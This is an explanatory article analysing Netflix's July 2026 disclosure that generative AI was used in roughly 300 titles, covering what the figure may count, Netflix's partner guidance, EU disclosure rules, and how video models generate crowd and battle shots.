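# Netflix's July 2026 disclosure that about 300 titles used generative AI

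## What Netflix told shareholders on 16 July 2026

Netflix is an American streaming company that makes and licenses films and series for an audience it estimates at close to a billion people. In its 16 July letter to shareholders, Netflix (2026) disclosed that productions had used generative AI in "roughly 300 of our titles" so far that year. Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from examples and instructions. A title is a film, series or other programme in the catalogue. Netflix said this use was most concentrated in post-production, the stage after filming that includes editing, visual effects, sound and colour.

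Before July, Netflix had mostly discussed its use of generative AI through single cases. Its October 2025 letter described how the makers of two productions had used the tools (Netflix, 2025), and its April 2026 letter wrote of generative AI's "potential" to get more out of its spending on programmes (Netflix, 2026). Neither letter gave a total. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, a report for the animation trade site Cartoon Brew, called the July figure a significant jump from the handful of examples Netflix had discussed before (Lang, 2026). Netflix certainly disclosed more in July, but it is harder to tell how much its use of generative AI had grown, since the number of cases a company chooses to discuss is a poor guide to the number that exist.

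### The letter and the interview

Every quarter, Netflix publishes a letter in which its managers explain the company's results to shareholders. The letter opens with "Fellow shareholders", uses "we" throughout, and has no individual's signature. Fund managers, analysts and journalists also read it, and most readers want to know whether the business is growing and what it will earn next.

Netflix also sends the letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of public companies. Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2026), dated 20 January, includes the letter as an exhibit, which the company describes as "furnished" and not "filed". Netflix (2026) attached the April letter to the same type of form. A section of US securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents but not furnished ones, although the general ban on securities fraud covers both. Netflix's managers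 therefore had good reason not to invent a number. But no auditor had to check it, and even the financial tables at the back of the July letter are labelled "unaudited".

The earnings interview followed the letter on the same afternoon. Netflix (2026) had announced on 15 June that it would publish results at about 1:01 p.m. Pacific time, just after the US stock market closes, and hold the interview live on YouTube at 1:45 p.m. The participants were co-chief executives Ted Sarandos and Greg Peters, chief financial officer Spence Neumann, and Spencer Wang, who runs investor relations. The questions come from sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokerages and write research on companies' shares for clients.

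In S&P Global Market Intelligence's transcript, *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), Wang reads out questions that analysts have submitted, at one point combining two that he found similar, and one or more of his colleagues answer. The analysts do not speak, so they cannot follow up on an answer they think is vague. This matters for a figure as loosely worded as "roughly 300", because the interview was the only time that day when an outsider could have asked Netflix in public what it had counted.

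Both were mainly about the second quarter of 2026. Revenue was $12.56 billion, 13% more than a year earlier. The operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, was 33.4%. Revenue growth had slowed from 16% in the first quarter, and the company forecast 12% for the third. Investors were unimpressed, and Fortune (2026) reported that the shares fell by as much as 9% in after-hours trading. Wang first asked his colleagues about the slowdown.

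### Five sentences in a fourteen-page letter

Netflix organised the July letter around the same three priorities as in April. It aims to give members more entertainment value (which covers programmes, live events, podcasts and games), use technology to improve the service and the business, and earn more from subscriptions and advertising. Generative AI in production has one paragraph under technology, between one on recommendations and search and one on tools for advertisers. The rest of the letter is mostly about revenue, viewing and advertising.

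A bullet point on the letter's first page prepares the reader for it. There Netflix wrote that it was using AI to improve the quality of its series and films, among other things. The bullet has nothing about speed or cost, and the number 300 is not in it. The paragraph itself is five sentences long and contains seven separate claims, in this order:

1. Use of generative AI by Netflix's "creative partners" is growing quickly, at every stage from concept to delivery.
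2. Productions have used generative AI workflows in roughly 300 titles in 2026.
3. The largest concentration of the work is in post-production.
4. The tools increasingly yield output of higher quality.
5. They do so more quickly than traditional methods.
6. They do so at a lower cost than traditional methods.
7. In some cases, productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without the technology.

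Netflix gave a number only for its claim about 300 titles. It claimed rapid growth but supplied no earlier count for comparison. In a single sentence, it compared quality, speed and cost with "traditional methods", which it did not describe. An outsider could test the claim that shots would otherwise have been omitted only with the budget and schedule of a particular production.

Others have repeated Netflix's claims with small slips that mostly make them firmer or larger. The "largest concentration" of work was in post-production, which means that no other stage had more, but that share could be half or less. Lang wrote that most of the work was done there, and Fortune put "the bulk of it" there. Fortune also dropped the "roughly" and gave the figure as 300, while the headline on Lang's article had "nearly 300". The figure sometimes circulates as "more than 300", which neither the letter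 nor the interview supports.

Netflix seems to use "GenAI workflow" to mean a work process in which generative AI software does at least one step. It set no minimum, so the 300 titles may have used very different amounts of generative AI. The same letter reports viewing in "views" and defines a view in a footnote as hours watched divided by running time, counted over the first 91 days after release, but it has no footnote for the sentence about the 300 titles.

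Netflix also begins the paragraph with use by its creative partners, meaning the filmmakers and companies that make programmes for it, but two sentences later writes that "we" are using the tools to get better output for less money. This may only be the usual style of a corporate letter, but a director using a tool to get a shot she wants isn't doing quite the same thing as a company using one to lower its costs. Netflix doesn't say in the paragraph how much of the growth comes from each.

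The disclosure closes with three examples: *Glory*, from India; *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, from Brazil; and *The American Experiment*, a documentary series from the United States. Netflix said their makers used generative AI for highly complex sequences, and listed enhanced crowds, historical battles and "worldbuilding establishing shots". (An establishing shot is a wide view, usually at the start of a scene, that shows where it takes place.) Netflix did not say which production used which kind of sequence. Lang noted that all three are live-action. Netflix identified no animated title among the roughly 300.

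### A question about savings

The subject came up in the second-to-last question of the interview. Sean Diffley of the investment bank Morgan Stanley asked what Netflix had learned so far from buying InterPositive, the filmmaking technology company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Netflix had announced the purchase in March. Diffley then asked whether savings could reduce the roughly $20 billion in cash that Netflix spends on programmes each year, or whether the company would more likely put them into more programmes and better pay for talent.

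Diffley's question, at least as Wang read it, didn't mention 300 titles. Sarandos brought up the figure. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, he began by saying that it was early days for InterPositive but that generative AI was starting to have an impact "across hundreds of our productions". He added that Netflix had other generative AI tools, and a little later repeated the sentence from the letter almost word for word, including "roughly 300". The interview is therefore not a second source for the number, because Sarandos was repeating what Netflix had said in the letter earlier that afternoon.

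Sarandos went beyond the letter in a few places. He said that *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", produced in half the time and at half the cost of previous options, which is the only measured saving Netflix offered that day. He expected the company to spend savings on more programmes, but did not answer the part of the question about pay. He also made a slightly stronger claim about the shots that generative AI had made possible. Netflix had written that productions would have had to leave them out "in some cases", while Sarandos, speaking of complicated shots such as crowds and battles, said "in many of the cases". He may have been speaking loosely, and one word is not much evidence, but the written version is safer to quote.

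Wang then moved on to a final question about acquisitions, and the session ended without anyone asking what qualifies a title for the count.

### From concept to delivery

Netflix wrote that generative AI is in use "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery". These are the usual stages of making a film or series, and the tools do different things at each one.

The software works in much the same way in each case. Its developers train it on very large collections of existing pictures, video, sound or text, and it learns patterns from them. A user then gives it an instruction, usually a written description and often a sketch, photograph or piece of footage as well, and it produces new material to match. By contrast, the AI that Netflix has used for many years to recommend titles chooses among existing ones. To fill a stadium with a crowd using conventional digital effects,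 artists build digital figures, animate them, light them to match the camera footage and have a computer calculate the finished image. With generative AI, they can ask for the crowd and then select and correct the results.

At the concept stage, writers, directors and designers decide what the programme is and roughly how it should look. Sarandos listed "set references" among filmmakers' current uses of the tools. Set references are pictures that show a designer or builder what a place might look like. A production designer who once collected photographs of places such as old railway stations can now generate images of an imaginary station in several styles before anyone pays to build the set.

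Pre-visualization normally refers to the rough images or animation that a crew makes before filming to plan its shots, though Netflix uses the term somewhat more broadly. Netflix's October 2025 letter gave the example of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish series whose producers used generative AI before filming to explore costume and set designs. Such images may shape everything the audience eventually sees, but they don't appear on screen.

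Netflix's list has no separate category for filming. The closest item is "sequence prep and shot planning," which Sarandos included in his answer and said makes the production itself smoother and faster. For example, a director might use AI to generate a few versions of a chase to plan where to put the cameras, then film the chase with real cars.

In post-production, by contrast, generated images can appear in the released programme. The producers of *Happy Gilmore 2*, an American comedy with Adam Sandler, used generative AI to make characters look younger in the opening flashback. They combined it with other machine learning and with volumetric capture, which records a performer in three dimensions. This matters for interpreting the July figure, because a single shot can be partly the work of generative AI and partly the work of older tools and the people who run them. The crowds, battles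 and establishing shots mentioned in the July letter also belong to this stage. These examples all concern pictures, and although post-production also includes sound, Netflix gave no example of generative AI in sound work in either the letter or the interview.

Delivery is the last stage, when the makers hand over the finished programme and the files Netflix needs to release it worldwide, such as soundtracks and subtitles in different languages. In July, Netflix named no use of generative AI at this stage. Its closest earlier example was in the October 2025 letter, where it described using the technology to adapt promotional material into other languages. But it presented that work as a benefit to members looking for something to watch, separately from its tools for filmmakers, so this may not be what it meant by "delivery" in July.

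## Which titles count towards the 300

Netflix might have counted every title that used generative AI at any one of these stages, or only those that used it for some kinds of work. Outsiders have to rely on one sentence in the July letter, where Netflix wrote that in 2026 "GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles". Almost every part of that sentence has more than one possible meaning, though some are much likelier than others.

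### Reading the sentence closely

Netflix probably used "workflow" in July to mean any way of getting a job done. In that sense, a designer who types one request into an image generator has used a generative AI workflow. The word has a stricter sense in the rules on generative AI that Netflix issued to its production partners in 2025. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* explains the "custom gen AI workflows" in those rules as pipelines built from several tools or models. For instance, a visual effects company might generate a crowd with one model, match it to the camera footage with another and sharpen the result with a third. If Netflix had meant this in July, the designer's single request wouldn't count, and the 300 titles would all involve fairly serious technical work. But Netflix left out the word "custom", and its previous sentence was about use by creative partners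 at every stage of production, which includes a lot of simple work.

The phrase "used in" leaves it unclear whether generated material has to appear in the released programme. A generated image can appear on screen, guide the people who build a set, or be rejected. Netflix's list of stages starts with concept, so planning material probably counts, though many readers will take "in" to mean on screen. It is unclear whether a production counts if it tried a tool and discarded the result.

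The number may be rounded. If Netflix rounded to the nearest ten, the true count was between 295 and 304, and if it rounded to the nearest hundred, between 250 and 349. "Roughly" could also mean that some cases were hard to classify and that the company never had an exact count. *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (Washenko, 2026), a report for the technology site Engadget, keeps Netflix's wording in quotation marks. This is the safest way to repeat the figure, because "nearly 300" and "more than 300" would imply that the count was below or above 300, which Netflix didn't specify.

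The 300 are probably programmes that Netflix commissioned or produced itself, perhaps with a few exceptions. Sarandos spoke of "our productions", and Netflix would struggle to find out how the makers of a licensed film had done their effects some years earlier. But "our titles" could also include licensed programmes. Netflix uses "title" both for programmes it commissions, which it markets as originals, and for those it licenses from the companies that made them. *What We Watched*, the first of its regular reports on viewing, gave hours for titles "original and licensed". The word "our" doesn't rule out licensed programmes either. *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026), which Netflix published on the same day as the letter, calls the children's programme *Ms. Rachel* "our most-watched kids title", although the letter includes Ms. Rachel among creators from "open content platforms",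 meaning services such as YouTube.

The count also depends on how Netflix treated seasons. The same viewing report has a figure for *Nemesis* Season 1 alone, a combined figure for all seasons of *The Night Agent*, and one for *Ms. Rachel* as a single title "across two seasons". If Netflix counted each season separately, the 300 titles could cover well under 300 programmes.

The 300 titles may not all be movies and shows. GamesRadar+'s *Netflix admits to using GenAI* (2026) gave the figure as "300 movies and shows", which is a sensible reading because pre-visualization and post-production are filmmaking terms. But Netflix also offers video podcasts, live events and games, and an analyst in the July interview used "titles" for games.

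The year refers to when the tools were used, not when the title was released. A film whose effects artists used them in June 2026 can count even if it isn't released until 2027. A series released in January 2026 may have had its last generated shot finished the previous autumn, in which case it doesn't count on a strict reading. "300 released titles" is therefore a misreading. Netflix didn't say that all 300 were out by 16 July, though they might have been, at a rate of nearly 11 a week since New Year. It also gave no closing date for the count. Lang put the use in the first half of the year, which ended on 30 June, while the viewing figures elsewhere in the letter run to 12 July.

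In a video interview (Netflix, 2026), Sarandos made the period even less certain by leaving out the year and saying that the largest concentration "to date" was in post-production. Someone who only watched the video could reasonably have taken 300 as a running total that included 2025 productions such as *Happy Gilmore 2*, in which case the number for 2026 alone would be lower. The letter is the better guide, but the difference matters to anyone comparing this figure with a later one.

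### Five test cases

Suppose a production designer generates a picture of a lighthouse to show the director, but the picture never appears on screen and isn't used to build a set. On the more likely reading of "used in", the title still counts, because Netflix's description includes the concept stage. Netflix may instead have left such titles out to keep the figure conservative, and the letter doesn't rule this out.

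Suppose an effects artist replaces a modern tower block behind two actors with generated rooftops in a three-second shot. Unless "workflow" is meant in its strict sense, the title counts, because the generated material is in the final footage and Netflix set no minimum. If the artist had painted the rooftops by hand, the title wouldn't count, even though the two versions might look identical.

A programme with 17 minutes of generated battle scenes counts on any reading. It also adds exactly as much to the total as the three seconds of rooftops. (*The American Experiment*, with its 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced" footage, is one title.)

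Netflix's wording is least clear on whether dubbing and subtitles count. A translated subtitle is new text and a synthetic voice is new sound, so software that produces either is generative AI in the ordinary sense. Netflix's list of stages also extends to delivery, and the company planned to expand its AI tools for adapting subtitles during 2026, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Netflix Reveals What We Watched Most Over 2025's Second Half* (2026). On the other hand, the July sentence follows one about creative partners, and directors usually have little to do with translated subtitles.

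Netflix needs subtitles in many languages for nearly everything it releases. If it used AI widely to make them, and that were enough to qualify a title, the total ought to be far above 300. So probably either AI-assisted subtitles don't count or Netflix wasn't yet making many of them.

Older machine-learning tools that don't generate anything should fall outside the count. Thurrott's *Netflix Revenues Grew 17 Percent in Third Quarter* reported after the October 2025 results that Netflix keeps its recommendation software separate from its plans for generative AI. Production software that finds every shot of a particular actor, or tracks a moving car so an artist can attach an effect to it, only analyses existing footage.

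A program that removes grain from a dark shot or enlarges old film to a higher resolution has to invent some detail, and people in the business disagree about whether to call that generative. Many of these functions are built into ordinary editing and effects programs. Forrester's research note *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings* (2025) reports that Netflix expected most uses of generative AI to be inside existing tools and products. An editor who presses a button to fill in a missing corner of the frame may not think of it as using generative AI, in which case nobody would report it.

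### The rules for production partners

Compiling the figure required information about hundreds of separate productions, most of them run by outside companies. Netflix already had a way to request this information through a document, *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, which it posted on its partner help site in August 2025. The document followed a dispute over *What Jennifer Did*, a 2024 true-crime documentary that appeared to include AI-generated photographs in place of real ones.

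The guidance rests on five conditions. Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025) lists them, and in plainer words they are as follows:

1. The output doesn't copy or closely recreate recognisable parts of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
2. The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on anything the production puts into it or gets out of it.
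3. Where possible, the partner runs the tool in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and won't be part of what the partner delivers.
5. The partner doesn't use the tool to replace or create performances, or to do work that a union contract covers, without consent.

Kidscreen reported that a partner who can confirm all five will probably need only to keep Netflix informed. In a passage the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Netflix tells anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of the five to raise the matter with their contact at the company, because "written approval may be required" (Willison, 2025).

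Some uses clearly need approval. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* lists changes to a character or performance, any generated material in the final product, and uses that materially affect union work. Partners should also avoid invented content that viewers could mistake for real events. Using the tools to come up with ideas is generally acceptable.

The fourth condition, that generated material must not appear in the finished work, usually decides whether a partner needs Netflix's approval. A generated image of a lighthouse that only the director sees can meet all five conditions, in which case the partner only has to mention it to Netflix. Three seconds of generated rooftops in the finished film need approval, however trivial they are. The sequences that Netflix praised in July appeared in finished programmes, so their makers should have sought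 approval if they were working under these rules. Netflix designed the guidance as a check on legal and creative risk, and it is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how much generative AI a production uses, because a month of concept art can require less review than one risky second of finished footage.

TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* says the rules apply to "partner vendors" as well as the main production company. These vendors may include post-production subcontractors. This matters because several firms in different countries can work on a series' effects, and the producer who deals with Netflix may not know which software each one used on a given shot.

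### Where the number may have come from

Netflix has not explained how it arrived at 300. What follows is inference from its rules.

Production partners must disclose any intended use of AI, according to *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, a notice from the American law firm Knobbe Martens. If they do, Netflix's staff have a record for each production, and someone could easily count the productions with at least one entry. That would explain why the company counted titles, because a report to a Netflix contact concerns a particular production, not a number of shots or minutes.

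A total based on all disclosures would include titles whose makers used generative AI only to come up with ideas, and some whose makers disclosed a plan to use it and then dropped the plan. A total based only on written approvals would be smaller. It would consist largely of titles with generated material in the final footage, plus those where the tools affected performances, union work or material belonging to others. The first total could be many times larger than the second, and either would fit the phrase "roughly 300 of our titles".

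If Netflix did rely on approvals, its statement that the largest concentration of "work" was in post-production may reflect which uses need approval. Generated material that reaches the screen needs approval, and most of it is added in post-production, while early sketches mostly don't need approval. Netflix's records would therefore show a concentration in post-production even if designers and directors used the tools just as often. "Work" might instead refer to hours or money, and the statement may be true on any measure, but the letter doesn't include enough detail to tell.

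Either kind of record would miss some uses. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at Knobbe Martens, told World Trademark Review that how well the guidance works would depend on whether partners comply, according to the firm. A vendor on a deadline may not mention a tool, or may not realise that a familiar program has a generative feature. Netflix's count would be too low if some uses went unreported, and too high if it included plans that were later abandoned.

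The count could also have come from Netflix's in-house operations, which presumably know which productions they have worked on. In the interview, Netflix executives named several that supply generative AI tools, including InterPositive, the visual effects business Eyeline and an animation lab. Netflix could have added up their projects, sent a questionnaire to producers, or combined several lists. The disclosure system is the most obvious source because it already covers outside partners, whose use of generative AI the letter is about, but nobody at Netflix has confirmed that the count came from it.

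### 300 out of how many

Netflix did not give a total number of titles to compare with the 300, so the disclosure doesn't show whether they are a large share of its programmes.

The 300 titles make up the smallest share when compared with the whole catalogue. Netflix reported that its viewing data for the first half of 2023 covered more than 18,000 titles, and 300 is about 1.7% of 18,000. The comparison is rough, because the 18,000 figure is three years older and counts only titles that members watched for more than 50,000 hours, although those made up 99% of viewing. It also includes both originals and licensed programmes, many of the latter finished long before anyone could have used generative AI. Some of the 300 may also still be in production, and so not yet in the catalogue.

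A newer total would fix only the first of these faults. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) also covered about 99% of viewing, so the reports' coverage has stayed much the same. Netflix announced that members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, but it did not give a total number of titles. The company is also moving from two viewing reports a year to one, with the next due in the first quarter of 2027.

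The more useful comparison would be with the number of programmes Netflix was making during the same months. Netflix did not give the number of originals it released in 2025 or early 2026 in either the letter or the announcement of the viewing report, so the exact share can't be calculated. If Netflix had a hypothetical 500 originals in production, 300 would be 60% of them, and generative AI would already be a normal part of making a Netflix programme. If it had 1,000, the share would be 30%, and most productions would not be using generative AI.

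Even if Netflix published how many originals it released in a year, dividing the 300 by that number wouldn't give an accurate percentage, because Netflix counted titles by when their makers used the tools. A year's releases leave out films still being edited and include some that crews finished the year before. The two counts would also have to treat seasons in the same way. Netflix wrote that it produces series and films in more than 50 countries, so 300 titles would average fewer than six per country. That makes the figure look less startling than it did in some headlines, though the titles are surely spread unevenly.

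Titles may also be the wrong thing to count, because the number of titles doesn't measure how much generated footage they contain. If each of the 300 had one generated shot of three seconds, the total would be 15 minutes. If each had 17 minutes, the total would be 85 hours, which is 340 times as much. Netflix could have reported "roughly 300" in both cases. A count of shots would distinguish them, and a count of minutes would do so better, since shots vary in length. Minutes are still imprecise, because a frame can be wholly generated or have only one generated face in the back row of a crowd.

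A count of titles shows how widely a tool has spread, but it is a poor measure of how heavily people rely on it, especially once the tool is common. A title is counted after its first use of the tool, however trivial, and further use on the same title doesn't change the count. Once almost every production has used generative AI somewhere, the count will stop rising even if the amount of generated footage doubles every year.

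Netflix claimed only that some step in making each of the 300 titles involved generative AI, not that software had written, performed or directed any of them, so it is wrong to call them "AI-generated shows".

### What viewers can find out

Netflix named three of the titles in the letter and published no list of the rest, so viewers have no way to check whether any other title is among the 300. In the letter, Netflix did not mention an on-screen label or a line in the credits, and neither did Sarandos in his answer.

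The partner guidance provides for disclosure to Netflix, and telling the audience is a separate decision. Forrester noted that the company wants creators to flag early any generated elements that would appear in public-facing output, which lets its staff deal with legal problems before release. The guidance also warns against content that viewers could mistake for real events. This gives viewers some protection and probably matters most in documentaries, where people expect photographs to be real. But a partner can comply with the warning by avoiding misleading images, without telling anyone that other images in the film are artificial.

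European law now requires somewhat more. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, just over two weeks after Netflix's letter. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

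The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, creative or fictional. For these, it is enough to disclose that such material exists, in a way that doesn't interfere with showing or enjoying the work. The disclosure doesn't have to interrupt a scene, and a notice in the credits or on the programme's page might be enough, though regulators and courts will have to work out the details. The Act also requires companies that supply generative tools to mark the output so that software can detect it, but this is of little direct use to viewers.

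These rules cover a different set of titles from Netflix's count. They don't cover the lighthouse that never reached the screen, because no viewer could be deceived by it. They most likely don't cover an invented city in a fantasy series either, because it resembles no existing place. A realistic generated scene of a historical event in a documentary series is much closer to what the lawmakers had in mind. The deepfake rule covers only images, sound and video, so it excludes translated subtitles, but it could well cover a synthetic copy of an actor's voice in another language. Even full compliance in Europe would therefore not produce a list of the 300, and the Act doesn't require Netflix to publish a total.

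### After July

Netflix reported its next results on 20 October 2026, and the coverage was mostly about topics other than generative AI. Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, reported a reduced forecast for advertising sales and plans to lay off about 6% of the workforce. Stout (2026), in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, wrote for people who work in production. He used the new letter and the call with executives to discuss what the results might mean for those who make Netflix programmes, but gave no new count of titles made with generative AI.

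An omission from a news article is only weak evidence that a long shareholder letter omits the same thing, and Netflix may have updated the figure somewhere with less publicity. Until a newer figure turns up, the one to use is "roughly 300", dated 16 July. Doubling it would give an unreliable estimate for the full year. Netflix wrote that use was growing quickly, which would push the total up, but a production that used the tools in both spring and autumn would still count only once.

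## What the tools made in the named productions

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) doesn't identify the vendors or tools used in the three productions it names, or specify which of them used AI for the crowds, battles and establishing shots it lists. Sarandos added a little about *The American Experiment* in the interview. For the other two, the subject matter is the best clue to what the tools made.

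### The American Experiment

*The American Experiment* is a five-part documentary series about the founding of the United States. Netflix released it on 24 June 2026, ten days before the country's 250th birthday. Brian Knappenberger directed it. Luminant and Playtone produced it, according to *The American Experiment on Netflix*, a page on Netflix's promotional site, Tudum.

Most of the story in *The American Experiment* takes place in the second half of the 18th century, before photography. According to PhillyVoice's *Philly stars in Netflix's 'The American Experiment'* (2026), the series runs from around the time of the French and Indian War through the revolution to George Washington's presidency, and more than 60 historians, politicians and others appear on screen. Pozirekides (2026), in *7 Revelatory Moments from The American Experiment Documentary*, adds that much of the series consists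 of letters, diaries and official documents, which 33 Americans read aloud, while the actor Martin Sheen reads Washington's words. Documentary makers usually illustrate such material with paintings, maps and actors in costume. This series also has re-enactments, along with the 17 minutes that Sarandos called "AI-enhanced footage".

The word "enhanced" suggests that a crew filmed something first and artists then added to it, for example by putting more soldiers behind a line of re-enactors, but it could also loosely include shots made entirely by software. Stills from the series don't show which meaning is right. TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* (2026) shows David D'Amico as Washington, standing on a balcony with another man above a street packed with people. POV Magazine's *What Place Does Artificial Intelligence Have in Documentaries?* (2026) includes a picture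 of a fleet of tall ships under a cloudy sky, described as computer generated. But effects artists were using computers to fill streets and harbours long before generative AI, and neither caption links its picture to the 17 minutes.

The seventeen minutes of enhanced footage take up less than 6% of the series' running time, since each episode runs for more than an hour, as Lucy Mangan noted in a Guardian review quoted in Broadcast's *It feels like the televisual equivalent of consuming a kale smoothie*. That is still a lot of effects work, as it would amount to 255 shots if the average shot lasted four seconds.

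Sarandos didn't say who made them. It could have been one of Netflix's in-house operations or an outside effects company.

### Glory and Brasil 70

*Netflix Used Generative AI in Almost 300 Titles* (Bland, 2026) describes *Glory* as an Indian thriller about boxers and revenge. *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* is a drama about the football team that won the 1970 World Cup in Mexico, Brazil's third title (the "tri" of the name). POV Magazine calls it a docuseries, but actors play the footballers.

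"Enhanced crowds" probably refers to work on at least one of the boxing and football programmes, since both need spectators. A big boxing match has a few thousand people around the ring, and the 1970 World Cup final drew more than 100,000 to the Azteca stadium in Mexico City. The historical battles almost certainly belong to *The American Experiment*, since neither of the other programmes is about a war. The establishing shots could come from any of the three.

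The makers of *Brasil 70* could check their generated crowds of supporters against colour television footage of the 1970 tournament, and viewers can do the same. Knappenberger had only paintings, prints and written descriptions of the 1770s, many of them by people who weren't there.

### One crowd shot, made two ways

The shot of Washington on his balcony can serve as an example, however the crew actually made it. The scene appears to show his inauguration as president in New York in 1789. Suppose the shot lasts five seconds, which is 120 frames at the usual 24 a second, and the director wants 3,000 people in the street but can pay for only 60.

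In the conventional method, the crew builds the balcony and perhaps the front of one house, then films those 60 extras in the part of the street nearest the camera. It often films them several times, moving them back and swapping their hats between takes. If the camera stays still, or a motorised rig repeats its movement exactly, an artist can combine the takes to turn 60 people into a few hundred.

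Further back, the people are digital doubles, three-dimensional computer models of real extras. A technician photographs some of the extras in costume from many angles, and software builds the models from the photographs. Artists vary the coats, heights and faces so that the copies don't look identical. Performers cheer, wave and shift their weight in a motion-capture studio. Crowd-simulation software distributes these recorded movements among the figures and makes them follow simple rules, such as facing the balcony and not walking through one another.

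Next, the artists work out how the real camera moved and light the digital street to match the weather on the day of filming. A computer then renders the shot, calculating how light falls on every figure and wall in each of the 120 frames. Finally, a compositor combines the layers into one picture, putting the filmed actors in front of the digital crowd, matching the blur and grain, and perhaps adding chimney smoke to hide an awkward join. If the director wants a woman in the third row to wave half a second later, an artist can change that one figure and render the shot again.

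With generative AI, the crew may still film the actors and the 60 extras, but the artists get the other 2,940 people in a different way. Companies differ in how they work, and the tools change quickly, but a typical sequence goes like this:

1. An artist takes one frame of the filmed shot and extends it, by painting or with an image generator, until it shows the whole street. The director approves this still picture, ideally with a historian's help, before anything moves.
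2. The artist gives the picture to a video model as a reference frame, with a written description of how the crowd should behave. Many tools also accept a rough guide to depth or camera movement, and a mask, which marks the part of the picture to leave alone. Here the mask would protect the actors on the balcony.
3. The model produces a different clip on every attempt. The artist makes dozens and picks the best, or takes the left side of one and the right side of another.
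4. Artists repair what is left. They paint out a jacket that looks too modern, regenerate a patch where two faces have run together, reduce flicker and raise the resolution.
5. A compositor combines the clip with the filmed actors, much as before.

This removes most of the modelling, motion capture and rendering, but the artists can no longer go into a scene to adjust one person, because they have only finished pictures.

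Making a usable scene with AI can take a long period of selection and repair after the first prompt. PBS's *Declarations*, a filmmaker's statement about a documentary on Black Americans in the Revolutionary War, describes how an artist made portraits of historical figures, which AI tools then animated. Each rendering went through "hundreds of iterations", then nearly a dozen rounds of notes from the creative team and its historical advisers. The filmmakers were defending their use of AI and had a reason to stress the effort, and Netflix's suppliers may work quite differently.

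### How a video model produces the clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to an enormous number of video clips, a little to some and so much to others that no picture remains. The model receives each noisy clip, usually with a caption, and predicts what to remove. When the prediction is off, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can turn noise into plausible video.

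To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise. It estimates what a clip matching the instructions would look like, removes some of the noise to move closer to that estimate, and repeats this, often a few dozen times. The street and the crowd emerge first, then hats and faces. The reference frame keeps the result close to the picture the director approved. The model usually works on all the frames of a short clip together, so a man walking left in the first second is normally still walking left in the third.

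The model normally keeps a crowd consistent from frame to frame, but a close look can reveal mistakes. It has learned which frames tend to go together, but it has no list of the people in the street and no plan of the buildings. When a woman passes behind a post, nothing in the program ensures that she comes out wearing the same bonnet.

Distant faces are a particular problem because models work on a compressed version of the video to save computing power. In Wan 2.1, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, each cell of the compressed version covers eight by eight pixels over four frames. A face in the back row may be no bigger than that, so a single cell has to represent the eyes, the mouth and their movement. Faces at the back of generated crowds therefore tend to smear or change from one moment to the next.

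Long shots are harder to generate than short ones because, in the usual design, the model compares every part of the clip with every other part. Doubling the length therefore requires about four times as many comparisons. Many 2025 models could generate only five or ten seconds at a time. An artist can extend a shot by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, but small errors accumulate, and that frame doesn't show anyone who has already walked out of view.

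The other difficulty is control. A written instruction can't specify where 3,000 people should stand. If the director likes everything except one man's wave, running the model again may change the whole crowd, and masking the man only limits how much changes. Researchers, some of them at Netflix, have been working on finer controls. *Go-with-the-Flow* (2025), by Ryan Burgert and colleagues, several of them at Eyeline, describes a way to control movement by shifting the starting noise from frame to frame along the path that an object or the camera should take. They trained the model so that the picture followed the noise. An artist could then drag part of an image roughly across the frame and get a clip with that movement. The method helps to put things in the right place but does less to preserve details such as the woman's bonnet.

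For now, generated crowds are safest when they appear in the background for a few seconds, behind something a crew has filmed. POV Magazine calls the crowd scenes in *The American Experiment* "fleeting", which is consistent with this.

### Battles and establishing shots

To film an 18th-century battle, producers usually hire re-enactors, who often own their uniforms and know the drill, and shoot them from low angles so that 40 men look like a regiment. Effects artists add digital ranks behind them, along with musket flashes and simulated smoke. Generative tools can also add ranks behind the same filmed line. The smoke helps by hiding faces and feet, where models make many of their mistakes.

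Close fighting is much harder to generate. When two men grapple, the model has to track whose arms are whose, and a musket can bend or switch from one man to the other mid-struggle. The legs of galloping horses pose a similar problem. A sensible director would film these moments with actors and use the software for the distant ranks.

Historical accuracy is a separate problem from realism. Video models learn from existing footage, and much of the footage of the American Revolution presumably comes from films, television and games, so the models' output will lean towards a screenwriter's idea of the war unless someone corrects it. A coat in the wrong colour for a regiment looks real, so only someone who knows the regiment will catch the mistake.

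Establishing shots suit the technology best because they last only seconds, show few faces up close and contain little action. Conventionally, an artist creates a digital matte painting of, say, Philadelphia in 1776, projects it onto simple three-dimensional shapes so that the camera can move slightly, and adds chimney smoke and a few moving figures. With generative AI, the artist can make the still picture and then use a video model to add the camera movement and smoke. If the director wants a second view from another street, however, the software may generate a city that doesn't match the first. Artists can avoid this by building a crude three-dimensional model of the town and using it to guide both shots.

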